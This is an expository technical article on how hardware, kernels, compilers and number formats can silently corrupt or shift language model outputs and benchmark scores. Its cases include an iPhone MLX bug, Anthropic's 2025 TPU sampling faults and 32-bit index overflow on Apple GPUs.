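# Hardware-Dependent Failures in Language Model Inference and the Validity of Benchmark Results

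## How a chip turns a prompt into text, and what a score assumes

A large language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Developers and buyers usually judge models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for grading the answers. The machine that runs the model can greatly affect those answers. In January 2026 a developer ran the same weights on two phones and asked, "What is 2+2?" An iPhone 15 Pro replied coherently, while an iPhone 16 Pro Max produced gibberish without stopping. An arithmetic benchmark run on the second phone would have given the model a score near zero.

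Most people run benchmarks on accelerators rather than phones. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an NVIDIA or AMD GPU, a Google TPU or an AWS Trainium. The same weights can also behave differently from one accelerator to another. Occasionally the difference is as large as it was between the two phones, but more often people can notice it only by comparing answers one by one. These differences arise in the steps that turn a prompt into an answer.

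### From prompt to text

The program that runs a model is its inference engine. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reserves the term for self-contained programs that load a transformer model and produce text with it. Nearly all current language models use the transformer design. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Hugging Face transformers.

Before the model sees a question, a chat template adds markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. Each token number selects a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and these vectors pass through several dozen layers. A layer has two main parts. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current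 one, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, in which every output number is a sum of products:

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here the $W_{ij}$ are weights and the $x_j$ come from the layer below. The sum can have thousands of terms. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications and as many additions for every token, so rounding can occur many times.

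After the last layer, one more multiplication gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score $z_i$ for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. In greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, the engine always takes the token with the highest logit. In random sampling, it draws a token according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. A common version, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators usually either do a single greedy run, assuming that greedy output is deterministic, or average the results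 of repeated random runs.

The engine appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. It caches intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so each step has to process only the newest. Generation ends when the model produces a special stop token or when the text reaches a length limit set by whoever runs the test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) points out that a response that hits the limit before reaching its answer counts as a failure, even if the reasoning so far was useful. A broken computation that never produces a stop token also runs to the limit, and the grader marks it wrong in the same way.

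Small numerical differences can turn into large differences in the text when the model selects a token. A slight change in the arithmetic usually changes the logits only slightly, but if two tokens have almost the same logit, that can be enough to swap their order and change which one is selected. The selected token becomes part of the input for every later step, so two runs that differ here go on to continue different texts. They often still reach the same answer, but this is not guaranteed.

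### What each layer of the stack can change

The inference stack is everything between a model's weights and the text it produces: the chip, driver, compiler, kernels, inference engine and settings. An evaluator typically chooses the top layers of this stack and uses whatever is already in place beneath them.

At the lowest level, the chip determines which number formats it handles directly and how it rounds. A defective chip can also return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The operating system controls the chip through software called the driver. Higher-level programs often choose which code to run based on what the driver reports about the hardware, so a mistake in that exchange can send a chip instructions meant for a different one.

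The compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for the chip and may rearrange the arithmetic to save time. A default setting lets XLA, the compiler for Google's TPUs, use 32 bits for operations that the model specifies in 16. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's account of faults in its Claude service, describes this setting.

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the accelerator. Two correct kernels for the same multiplication can add up the products in a different order, and because the chip rounds as it adds, the order can change the last digits of the sum. Kernels can also differ in how they break ties. Pape and colleagues report that when two logits are exactly equal, PyTorch (the library underneath Hugging Face transformers) picks the token with the lower ID, while the engine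 LMDeploy runs a parallel search whose result depends on hardware timing.

To keep the chip busy, the engine packs requests from several users into one batch, and the size of the batch affects how kernels split their sums. One user's request can therefore change another user's output, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. Some engines also change the task by inserting an extra token at the start of the prompt or lowering the logits of words that have already appeared, unless the user turns this off.

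Each run also has settings for temperature, length limit, number format, batch size and the number of chips that share the model. Whoever runs the model can choose some of these freely, but others depend on which machines are available that day. Customers using a hosted model see almost none of this. Anthropic serves Claude on AWS Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, according to InfoQ (2025), so one model name can refer to at least three different stacks.

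### How many digits a number keeps

Computers store fractional numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, $\pm 1.f \times 2^e$. The number of bits used for the fraction $f$ determines how many significant digits are kept, and the number used for the exponent $e$ determines how large or small the stored number can be. Most of what follows involves three of these formats.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Significant bits | Step just above 1 | Largest finite value |
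|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 24 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Each format has one more significant bit than it stores, because the leading bit is always 1 and doesn't need to be stored. FP32 keeps about seven decimal digits, FP16 a little over three and BF16 a little over two. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores as roughly 1.00012004 and both 16-bit formats round to 1.

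The loss of precision matters most when the top two tokens have nearly equal logits. Suppose their exact logits are 12.33 and 12.30. The first token should rank higher, with a probability about 3% greater than the second's. But between 8 and 16, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so both logits round to 12.3125 and the kernel's tie-breaking rule determines which token is chosen. FP16 has steps of about 0.0078 in that range, so the two logits remain different.

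Stacks use 16-bit formats anyway, because they halve the memory needed for the weights and run faster. BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but gives up precision, while FP16 keeps more of the precision and has a much smaller range. That range matters when programs hide a token from attention by giving it a very large negative score, such as minus one billion. BF16 and FP32 can hold that number, but on the machine discussed in an Apple developer forum thread, *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)*, it became minus infinity when stored in FP16. If every score in a row becomes minus infinity, the usual softmax calculation has no defined result, and the chip returns NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to whatever later layers compute from it. The thread concerns image generation, but language models use the same softmax operation.

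### What a published score leaves out

Put together, a benchmark score on $N$ questions is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{grade}\big(\text{text}(\text{weights}, \text{prompt}_i, \text{stack})\big)$$

where the grade is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A results table prints $S$ next to the name of the model. Doing so treats the last argument as if it were absent: the number is supposed to belong to the model, and any competent machine should give the same one, or near enough. Verma objects that inference is itself part of the measurement, and would read a result as a statement about a particular set of weights under particular conditions. That seems right as a matter of logic. Whether it matters in practice depends on how much $S$ moves when the stack changes, and the controlled evidence on that comes mostly from open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download)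 of about 3 to 30 billion parameters on NVIDIA chips. It is a thin basis for claims about the largest models or about other makers' hardware.

The assumption can fail in two ways. One is an infrastructure fault, a defect in the chip, its software or its configuration that makes the computation produce an incorrect result. For example, a kernel may read the wrong part of memory, or a compiler may emit incorrect instructions. Even large providers have these faults. InfoQ reported that Anthropic attributed a period of degraded Claude answers in August and September 2025 to "infrastructure bugs alone".

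The other is numerical drift, in which small rounding differences between correct computations lead to different text. Correct results can differ in their last digits, so evaluators need a range of acceptable values. Numerical analysis gives a rough estimate of that range. If a chip adds $n$ products and each rounding has a relative error of at most $u$, the total can differ from the exact sum by up to about $n\,u$ times the sum of the products' absolute sizes. For 4,096 products added in FP32, $u$ is $2^{-24}$ and the bound is about 0.02% of that sum. An error far larger than this points to a fault. But the bound describes the worst case for a single operation and is little help in predicting the error after dozens of layers, so evaluators mostly compare the suspect run with a reference run on a trusted chip and engine.

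The boundary is not always clear. Carrying out an operation in FP32 when the program asked for BF16 makes that operation more accurate, but the extra accuracy can break another part of the program that relies on both rounding in the same way. *A postmortem of three recent issues* names such a mixture of precisions as the root cause of one of Anthropic's bugs. Hidden engine defaults are also hard to classify. An engine that penalises repeated words may do all its arithmetic correctly and still run a different test from the one the evaluator described. Pape and colleagues treat these defaults separately from drift because a user who knows about them can usually correct them.

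### Repeatable and still wrong

The natural check on a doubtful score is to run the benchmark again. This tests reliability, meaning whether the score repeats. It does not test validity, meaning whether the score measures the model's ability. A simple model of a score shows the difference:

$$S_{\text{observed}} = A + b_{\text{stack}} + e_{\text{run}}$$

$A$ is the score the model would earn on a sound stack, $b$ is a constant error that a particular stack adds, and $e$ is noise that changes from run to run. (A single $b$ is a simplification, because the stack's effect varies from question to question.) Averaging over many runs shrinks the noise but does not change $b$.

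A kernel with a programming error might always return zero for part of each attention layer. If decoding is greedy and nothing else varies, the model will give the same damaged answer to a question every time. A hundred runs will produce identical scores, and an evaluator who looks only at the spread will conclude that the measurement is accurate. With random sampling on a working machine, scores vary between runs, but their average can still be a good estimate of how the model performs at the temperature used.

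Repeating a run cannot settle cases of drift either. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) describes a Mac and a small RB3 computer that each repeated their own answers exactly but gave different answers from each other, even when both received identical token numbers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports something similar for number formats on a single system, where BF16 reproduced its own output from run to run but gave different text from FP16 on some prompts. In the first case, neither machine's output is obviously the model's real answer. If both machines compute within the limits of rounding, the weights do not determine which of two nearly tied words comes next, and an evaluator can at most estimate how much the score varies across acceptable stacks.

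The kind of repeatability needed also depends on the purpose. Verma distinguishes text that is identical byte for byte, the same outcome on each task, and stable overall statistics. A developer hunting for a bug may need identical text. Someone comparing two models on a leaderboard usually needs only stable statistics, provided that the stack's constant error is small or the same for both models.

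## Recognising output broken by one chip

An infrastructure fault is easiest to recognise when it ruins every answer. If a model answers sensibly on one machine and prints strings of symbols on another, few people will mistake the second result for a measure of its ability. Other faults affect only a few requests or the end of a large batch, or leave the text grammatical but with slightly worse word choices. An evaluator normally has to work back from the symptom to the cause, which is hard because several causes can produce the same symptom. Even the people closest to a fault sometimes blame the wrong component.

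### Gibberish from one phone

A developer running small open-weight models with MLX, Apple's machine learning library, got only gibberish from his iPhone 16 Pro Max, even in reply to "What is 2+2?" He blamed his own code for three days, then tried the same code on an old iPhone 15 Pro, where it worked. That phone had an older operating system, so he updated it to match the newer phone, and the code still worked.

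He then set the temperature to zero and printed the model's internal values, layer by layer, on both phones. The inputs were identical. At a later step, the old phone produced 53.875, 62.5625 and −187.75, and the new one produced 191.5, 23.625 and 173.75. A Mac's values matched the old phone's to the last digit. The first pair of values differ by about 138, while neighbouring FP16 numbers near 54 are 0.03 apart, so ordinary rounding is not a plausible explanation.

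This is good evidence that the new phone computed wrongly, but it does not show why. The developer blamed a defect in his phone's Neural Engine, a separate processor for machine learning. Readers of his account pointed out that MLX runs on the phone's GPU, not the Neural Engine. Some of them attributed the failure to MLX itself. Apple's newer GPUs contain extra matrix units called neural accelerators, and these readers said MLX wrongly treated the iPhone 16 Pro as having them and selected kernels that require them. MLX's developers posted a fix on 29 January 2026, the day after the developer's article. One reader objected that the changed lines could not affect that phone. Another replied that the effect depends on the name and generation number each phone model reports to the software.

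A few days later the developer ran the same code on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, where it worked, and he took this to confirm that his old phone was defective. But the iPhone 17 Pro Max does have neural accelerators, so the code should work on it under either explanation. A better test would be to run the old version of MLX on a second iPhone 16 Pro Max, or the fixed version on the original phone, and he reported neither. Apple's own language features had also never finished downloading on the old phone, which he saw as further evidence of a defect. But many other users had the same complaint, and a stalled download is weak evidence of faulty arithmetic.

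The software explanation seems more likely, since it accounts for a complete failure in a phone that otherwise worked, without requiring a rare manufacturing defect. A defective unit invalidates only its own scores, whereas a detection bug invalidates those from every phone of that model running that version of the library.

### Kernels that nobody ran

A kernel can also be wrong for only one number format. Developers often quantise a model, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and each width may need its own kernel. *Fix*, a 2026 change to a version of MLX for AMD chips, repaired the matrix multiplication for 8-bit models after several 8-bit Qwen models had produced garbage on AMD hardware. The kernel was probably the cause, because the models the contributor tested gave correct output after the change.

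The tests for a program built on this library originally covered only 4-bit models, so they would have missed the fault. The program's developer added an 8-bit model to the tests in April 2026. However, GitHub's free test machines run the code only on ordinary processors or Apple GPUs, so the tests still don't run the AMD kernel that failed unless someone supplies an AMD machine.

Other faults appear only when certain operations run in sequence. To save time, engines fuse several steps into one kernel, for instance a matrix multiplication, the addition of a constant vector and a function that sets negative values to zero. One TensorFlow user found that this sequence gave wrong results on an Apple GPU. The results became correct when he dropped the last step or used an equivalent operation for the addition, probably because either change kept the software from choosing the fused kernel. Testing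 each operation separately would not have revealed the fault.

### Numbers too large for their format

A result much above FP16's limit of 65,504 becomes infinity. Exponentials reach this limit quickly, since $e^x$ passes it when $x$ is about 11.09. A post on Apple's developer forum, *Silent FP16 Overflow in coremltools*, gives this threshold for one of several operations that overflow on the Neural Engine. Another is softplus, a smooth function that some networks apply between layers:

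$$\text{softplus}(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$$

For $x = 12$ the correct answer is 12.000006, which FP16 would store as 12. A program that follows the formula literally first computes $e^{12}$, about 162,755. That overflows, and the logarithm of infinity is infinity. The post recommends an equivalent formula:

$$\text{softplus}(x) = \max(x, 0) + \log(1 + e^{-|x|})$$

The exponent is now never positive, so the exponential never exceeds 1. According to the post, PyTorch's automatic mixed precision avoids the problem by keeping such operations in FP32, but the Neural Engine offers no such fallback, so developers have to change the formula. Softmax needs the same precaution. Well-written kernels subtract the largest score $m$ in a row before taking exponentials, which leaves the probabilities unchanged:

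$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i - m}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - m}}$$

Infinity can be harmless, as when a program uses minus infinity to hide a token from attention. But calculations such as infinity minus infinity or zero times infinity give NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single one in a token's vector spreads to the whole vector at the next matrix multiplication, and attention can carry it to later tokens.

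In *MPS bf16 softmax produces NaN on M5 Max (regression from M4)*, a user subtracted the maximum from a row of identical values and got NaN instead of zeros. A correct kernel would also produce NaN if every value in the row had already become minus infinity. The user blames a fused kernel and believes that Apple fixed the problem for the M4 chip but not for the M5. Both explanations fit the symptom, so the cause remains uncertain.

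When every logit is NaN, the output depends on how the software searches for a maximum. PyTorch treats NaN as larger than any number and typically returns the first one, which is token 0. In GPT-2's vocabulary, and in several later ones modelled on it, token 0 is the exclamation mark, so the model prints exclamation marks until it reaches the length limit. In random sampling, PyTorch normally stops with an error if any of the probabilities are NaN. Greedy decoding, which many benchmarks use, has no such check, so the same fault can pass without a warning.

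Older NVIDIA chips such as the V100 and T4 have no native support for BF16, so people usually convert BF16 models to FP16 to run them there. An internal value of about 100,000 fits in BF16 but becomes infinity in FP16. Whether this happens depends on the model and sometimes on the prompt, so a model may answer short questions correctly on such a chip and fail on longer ones.

### Stray characters and missing words in Claude

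In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic published a postmortem on 17 September, and a third-party copy, Anthropic (2026), gives the technical detail. Three bugs had overlapped. One sent some short requests to servers configured for very long prompts and was unrelated to chip arithmetic. The other two occurred on Google TPUs and affected only Anthropic's own service, not Amazon's or Google's.

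The more visible TPU fault began on 25 August with a wrong configuration on the servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Answers to English questions could contain a Thai or Chinese word in the middle, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic then added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It did not publish which setting was wrong, so outsiders have to take this diagnosis largely on trust.

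The other TPU fault concerned the choice of the next token. Claude uses top-p sampling, so the software has to rank tokens by probability. Ranking the whole vocabulary is slow, particularly because Anthropic splits each model across dozens of chips and has to combine their probabilities. A top-k operation is faster because it finds only the $k$ most probable tokens. Anthropic used an approximate version, which is faster still but may miss some tokens near the bottom of the list. This hardly matters, because the model would rarely choose those tokens anyway.

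An earlier problem had hidden the fault in this operation. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes discarded the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated its probabilities in BF16, but the compiler carried out some later operations in FP32 because that is the native format of the TPU's vector processor. As a result, two operations could identify different tokens as the most probable.

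Suppose, for example, that the top token has a probability of 0.702 in FP32. BF16 can represent only multiples of about 0.0039 in this range, so it rounds that probability to 0.703125. If one step stores the maximum in BF16 and the next compares FP32 probabilities against it, keeping only tokens that reach the maximum, the top token falls short and is dropped. Each step is accurate to within the precision of its own format. XLA allows this mix of formats by default, so the compiler was working as designed.

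The engineers added a workaround in December. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug that made the approximate top-k operation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The operation could then drop the most probable token rather than an unlikely one.

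Losing that token can change an answer greatly without making it unreadable. Suppose the best token has a probability of 95% and another has 2%. If the best one disappears, the sampler rescales the remaining 5%, and the other token's probability rises to 40%. The replacement will often still be a real word that fits the sentence grammatically.

The bug was hard to isolate because the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The result also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually reduced the bug to a short program that gave the right answer on an ordinary processor, which is strong evidence of a compiler fault. They sent the program to the compiler's developers at Google.

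Anthropic confirmed the bug for Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that matched the symptoms. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's earlier incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists both Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 as affected by its second issue, from 26 August to 5 September. The postmortem is probably the better guide to which models were affected, because it came later and makes more cautious claims.

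Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some more operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks before and during these deployments, but none detected the decline users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A stray Thai word in a chain of reasoning may alarm a reader, but the grader still marks the answer correct if the model goes on to reach the right number.

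Averages also hide rare faults. Anthropic gave rates only for the routing bug, which at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a fault at that rate made half of the correct answers it touched wrong, a model that would have scored 80% would score 79.7%. Nobody would notice that drop on a benchmark of 500 questions, where random selection of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. Under the same assumption, the score would drop by more than six points, which a benchmark could detect, but only if someone ran it on the affected servers during that hour.

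Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the failures harder to reproduce. According to Anthropic's incident notice, detailed reports from users helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

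Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones, and it planned to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought Anthropic relied too much on evaluations. He noted that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its results, and he saw no sign of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known answer.

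He has a point, because comparing a top-k operation with a full sort takes little compute and needs no language model. But the operation might well have passed a test in isolation, because the bug depended on batch size and the surrounding operations. A useful test would have had to run the operation inside the complete program at many batch sizes.

### Errors that begin at a fixed size

Batch size also matters in a fault that is much better documented, in PyTorch's software for Apple GPUs. Attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens in a text. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. For $B$ texts, $H$ heads and $L$ tokens per text, the number of scores is

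$$B \times H \times L^2$$

With 32 attention heads, eight texts of 4,096 tokens each produce exactly $2^{32}$ attention scores (about 4.3 billion), the most that 32-bit integers can number. If a program numbers the scores with 32-bit integers, the count wraps round to zero at the ninth text, and the program reads the first text's data again.

Niimi (2026), in *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range*, describes behaviour that matches this pattern in batched matrix multiplication, which the standard form of attention uses. On macOS 14, PyTorch stopped with an error message when the result was too large. After an upgrade to macOS 27, the same machine completed the calculation but returned wrong values without a warning.

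Niimi varied the size, layout and number format of the inputs and compared every result with a 64-bit calculation on the main processor. In the largest set of tests, 1,285 of 1,596 runs were correct, 214 stopped with an error and 97 were silently wrong. Some tests used inputs that encoded their own position, so that each wrong output showed which data the chip had read by mistake. Much depended on whether an input was a "view", meaning that PyTorch reads existing data in a different arrangement without copying it. The outcomes followed a few rules:

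- If the result has more than $2^{32}$ entries and one input is a transposed view (rows and columns exchanged), the whole result is wrong. The chip's output is what it would be if nobody had exchanged them.
- If the result has more than $2^{32}$ entries and neither input is transposed, the result is correct.
- For smaller results, a view with at least $2^{31}$ entries causes an error message.
- For smaller results, an ordinary input with more than $2^{32}$ entries gives wrong values only for the part beyond that point.

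Making a job slightly larger can turn an error message into a silent failure. In one arrangement, a batch of 65,535 matrices gave correct results, a batch of 65,536 stopped with an error, and a batch of 65,537 ran without an error but gave entirely wrong results.

The diagnosis is unusually firm. The rules reproduce all 1,376 outcomes with random inputs. A second Mac with a different chip gave identical results in all 6,156 comparable runs, including the wrong values, which rules out a defective unit. An NVIDIA A100 computed the same operations correctly in all 2,530 runs, which rules out a general problem with calculations of this size. However, both Macs had M2-generation chips. Apple's kernels are also closed, so Niimi could describe the misreading but not find the line of code responsible.

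To test the effect on a real task, Niimi ran a small language model that labels tweets as negative, neutral or positive. The model has 12 attention heads, and each tweet was padded to 512 tokens, so the number of attention scores in a batch should pass $2^{32}$ partway through the 1,366th tweet. With 1,365 tweets in a batch, every output matched the reference, and with 1,366, only the last one was wrong. With 2,048 tweets, the final 683 outputs were all corrupted, and accuracy fell from 71.3% to 63.9%.

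Accuracy fell further on the corrupted tweets than that overall score suggests. The model labelled 661 of the 683 corrupted tweets neutral, and its accuracy on them fell from 72.3% to 50.1%, about what it would get by answering "neutral" every time. Accuracy would have fallen less, or not at all, on a dataset with more neutral tweets. When Niimi shifted the order of the tweets, the errors stayed at the same positions in the batch and affected different tweets.

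This model classifies text, but it used the same "eager" attention code that Hugging Face transformers offers for generative models. During generation, the risk is mostly limited to the first step, when the model reads the prompt. Each later step computes scores for only one new token per text, so the number of scores stays far below the limit. A long prompt can cause the fault even without a large batch. By the formula above, a single prompt of about 11,600 tokens produces more than $2^{32}$ scores in a model with 32 heads. Evaluators can avoid the fault by splitting large batches, or by using fused attention in a recent version of PyTorch, since fused attention was also wrong in releases up to 2.12.1.

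NVIDIA chips have a fault at the same boundary. On the A100, a PyTorch function that should list the whole numbers in order returned zeros from position $2^{32}$ onwards. Few people test sizes this large, so Niimi did not treat the NVIDIA results as the correct answers.

### How often other makers' chips disagree

These cases were found because somebody noticed a problem, but Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched for problems systematically in *Mind the Gap*. They collected about 4,000 real models from many areas of machine learning, cut their sequences of operations into pieces and joined the pieces at random to make 100,000 new models. They ran each new model with the same random inputs on an NVIDIA H200, an AMD MI300X, an Intel Max 1100, a Huawei Ascend 910B and a Mac with an M4 Pro.

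About 88,000 of these models ran on all five machines. The researchers counted two outputs as different if any number in them differed by more than 0.0005 plus 0.01% of its size. Outputs differed from NVIDIA's for 0.2% of the models on AMD, 0.4% on Intel, 5.1% on Huawei and 14.1% on the Mac.

The 14.1% figure for the Mac comes from running random inputs through random assemblies of operations, many of which a language model never uses, so it does not estimate the share of benchmark answers that a Mac gets wrong. A difference from NVIDIA also does not prove that the other chip is at fault. The researchers examined only a sample of the disagreements by hand, so the share caused by real faults is unknown. They tested one machine of each kind, with the software available in 2025. The ranking of the vendors is probably more informative than the percentages.

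The individual faults are more informative for an evaluator. Wen and colleagues found 13 faulty operations on the Huawei chip, most of which matter only for training, and 11 on the Mac. One of the faulty Mac operations was padding, which adds entries to the edge of a list. Beyond a certain size, such as 65,536 entries for a simple list, padding overwrote the existing data.

Some chips also hid failed calculations. On the Mac, an operation that only rearranges data sometimes replaced NaN with zero, and on the AMD chip a normalising operation appeared to replace NaN with estimates based on neighbouring values. An evaluator who looks for NaN in the final output would find none, and the model might still produce readable text from the replacement values.

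The AMD chip also let some invalid memory accesses pass. When a program tried to read past the end of a table, the NVIDIA and Intel chips normally stopped with a clear error. The AMD chip raised about 1,700 fewer of these errors, and many of the affected models ran to the end with plausible-looking output. A language model looks up each token's vector in a table, so pairing a model with the wrong tokenizer can cause this kind of invalid read. The mistake would probably cause a crash on an NVIDIA chip, but on an AMD chip it might appear as a low score instead.

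Compilers added a few more differences. The researchers took the roughly 77,000 models that agreed on every chip and reran them with PyTorch's compilers switched on. On the Mac and the Huawei chip, about 1.1% gave a different result from the same chip's uncompiled run, mostly by a wide margin. An evaluator who turns on compilation to save time therefore changes the stack, even if the chip and weights stay the same.

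### Chips that fail on their own

Every fault described so far, except possibly the iPhone's, would recur on another unit of the same chip running the same software. Silent data corruption, by contrast, comes from a defect in one particular chip. Niimi cites two 2021 studies of large computer fleets, one by Dixit and colleagues and one by Hochschild and colleagues. Both found defective processors that caused failures on individual machines, often intermittently. These studies predate the current use of language models and do not show how often a defective accelerator corrupts a model's answer.

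The effect of a single wrong bit on an answer depends on which bit it is. In BF16, changing the last fraction bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, an error no larger than ordinary rounding. Changing the top exponent bit gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Most models rescale each vector between layers, so one enormous entry pushes all the others towards zero. If that entry overflows before the rescaling, it can fill the vector with NaN. The engine caches results for earlier tokens, so a damaged value can also affect the rest of the answer after the chip is computing correctly again.

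An intermittent defect has no typical appearance. It might ruin one answer, change a single word in another and leave the next hundred untouched. The most useful sign is that the errors all come from one machine. If a provider spreads requests over hundreds of accelerators and one is defective, a benchmark run will contain a few inexplicable failures, and a second run will contain different ones. This looks much like ordinary sampling variation.

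### From symptom to likely cause

The table lists what to check first for each symptom. Several of its suggestions are based on one or two cases, so they are starting points for an investigation and cannot replace a comparison with a reference run.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish from the first word, on every prompt | Kernel meant for a different chip; broken kernel for one number format; defective unit | iPhone 16 Pro Max; 8-bit Qwen models on AMD |
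| One character repeated to the length limit | NaN in the logits, often after FP16 overflow | BF16 model converted to FP16 for an older chip |
| A phrase or sentence repeated endlessly | Often the model itself, especially in greedy decoding; also a missing stop token or damaged cache | None among these cases |
| Characters from another script, or odd syntax errors, in otherwise normal text | Fault in the probabilities or in token selection | Claude on TPUs, August 2025 |
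| Readable text with strange word choices that come and go | Sampler that loses likely tokens | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Errors only late in a large batch, or one label chosen far too often | Index that wraps round | The tweet classifier tested by Niimi |
| Good answers to short prompts and bad answers to long ones | Overflow; size limit in a kernel; requests sent to the wrong servers | Long prompts with eager attention on a Mac |
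| Errors that stay with one machine | Silent data corruption | The 2021 fleet studies |
| Different wording of similar quality | Ordinary rounding differences, which are not a fault | Two working chips of different makes |

A phrase that repeats endlessly is the least reliable of these signs, because language models can also fall into loops on working hardware, particularly smaller models that always take the most probable token. A row of exclamation marks is much stronger evidence of a fault, because a model on working hardware is very unlikely to produce one in answer to an ordinary question.

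Faults are most likely to escape notice when the output is still fluent. A sampler that drops the most probable token usually picks another real word. If a chip replaces NaN with zero, the model continues from wrong but finite numbers, and an invalid memory access can return values that look normal. Small bit errors may change only a digit in a calculation. In each case the answer looks like an ordinary model mistake, and a grader that checks only the final answer counts it as an ordinary mistake.

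Some benchmarks can miss even a severe fault because they don't require the model to generate text. A common type of multiple-choice test compares the model's logits for the letters A, B, C and D and records the letter with the highest logit. If a broken chip corrupts the logits, the test still records a valid letter, using a default choice if all four are NaN. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model with scrambled logits will score about 25%, the same as a working model that has not learned the subject.

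## Estimating how much scores differ between working chips

The same model can get different scores on two chips that both work correctly. Their calculations differ only in the last digits, but over a long answer these differences often change the text and sometimes the grade. How much the score changes depends mainly on the number format, the length of the answers and the number of questions in the benchmark.

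### Why the order of addition matters

On paper, the order in which someone adds three numbers makes no difference. On a chip it can, because the chip rounds after each addition. With its eight significant bits, BF16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 256. Adding another 1 has the same result. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, nothing is lost:

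$$(256 + 1) + 1 \;\to\; 256 + 1 \;\to\; 256$$

$$256 + (1 + 1) \;\to\; 256 + 2 \;\to\; 258$$

Addition on a chip is not associative, meaning that the way the numbers are grouped can change the total. Higher precision shrinks the discrepancies but does not remove them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines used 64-bit arithmetic to add four numbers and their negatives, which should total zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

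Real kernels lose less precision than the BF16 example suggests because they usually keep the running total in FP32 or something close to it, and round to BF16 only when the sum is complete. Adding the same numbers in two different orders then gives totals that differ by perhaps one part in a million, and both usually round to the same BF16 number. Occasionally the totals lie near the midpoint between two adjacent BF16 numbers and round in opposite directions. The values passed to the next layer then differ by 0.4 to 0.8%.

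### What changes the order

A chip can divide the additions in a matrix multiplication in many ways. One processing unit can add all the products for an output, or several units can each add a share and combine their subtotals. Libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS contain many kernels for the same multiplication and choose one according to the chip and the sizes of the matrices.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the number of pieces a sum is split into can depend on the chip. They applied a common rule that splits each sum into enough pieces to use the whole chip. For one multiplication, the rule gave 2 pieces on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100, because the chips have different numbers of processing units. They also ran seven multiplications through cuBLAS in FP32, with identical inputs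 on each chip. None gave identical bits on all three chips, though two chips sometimes gave the same result when cuBLAS selected the same kernel for both.

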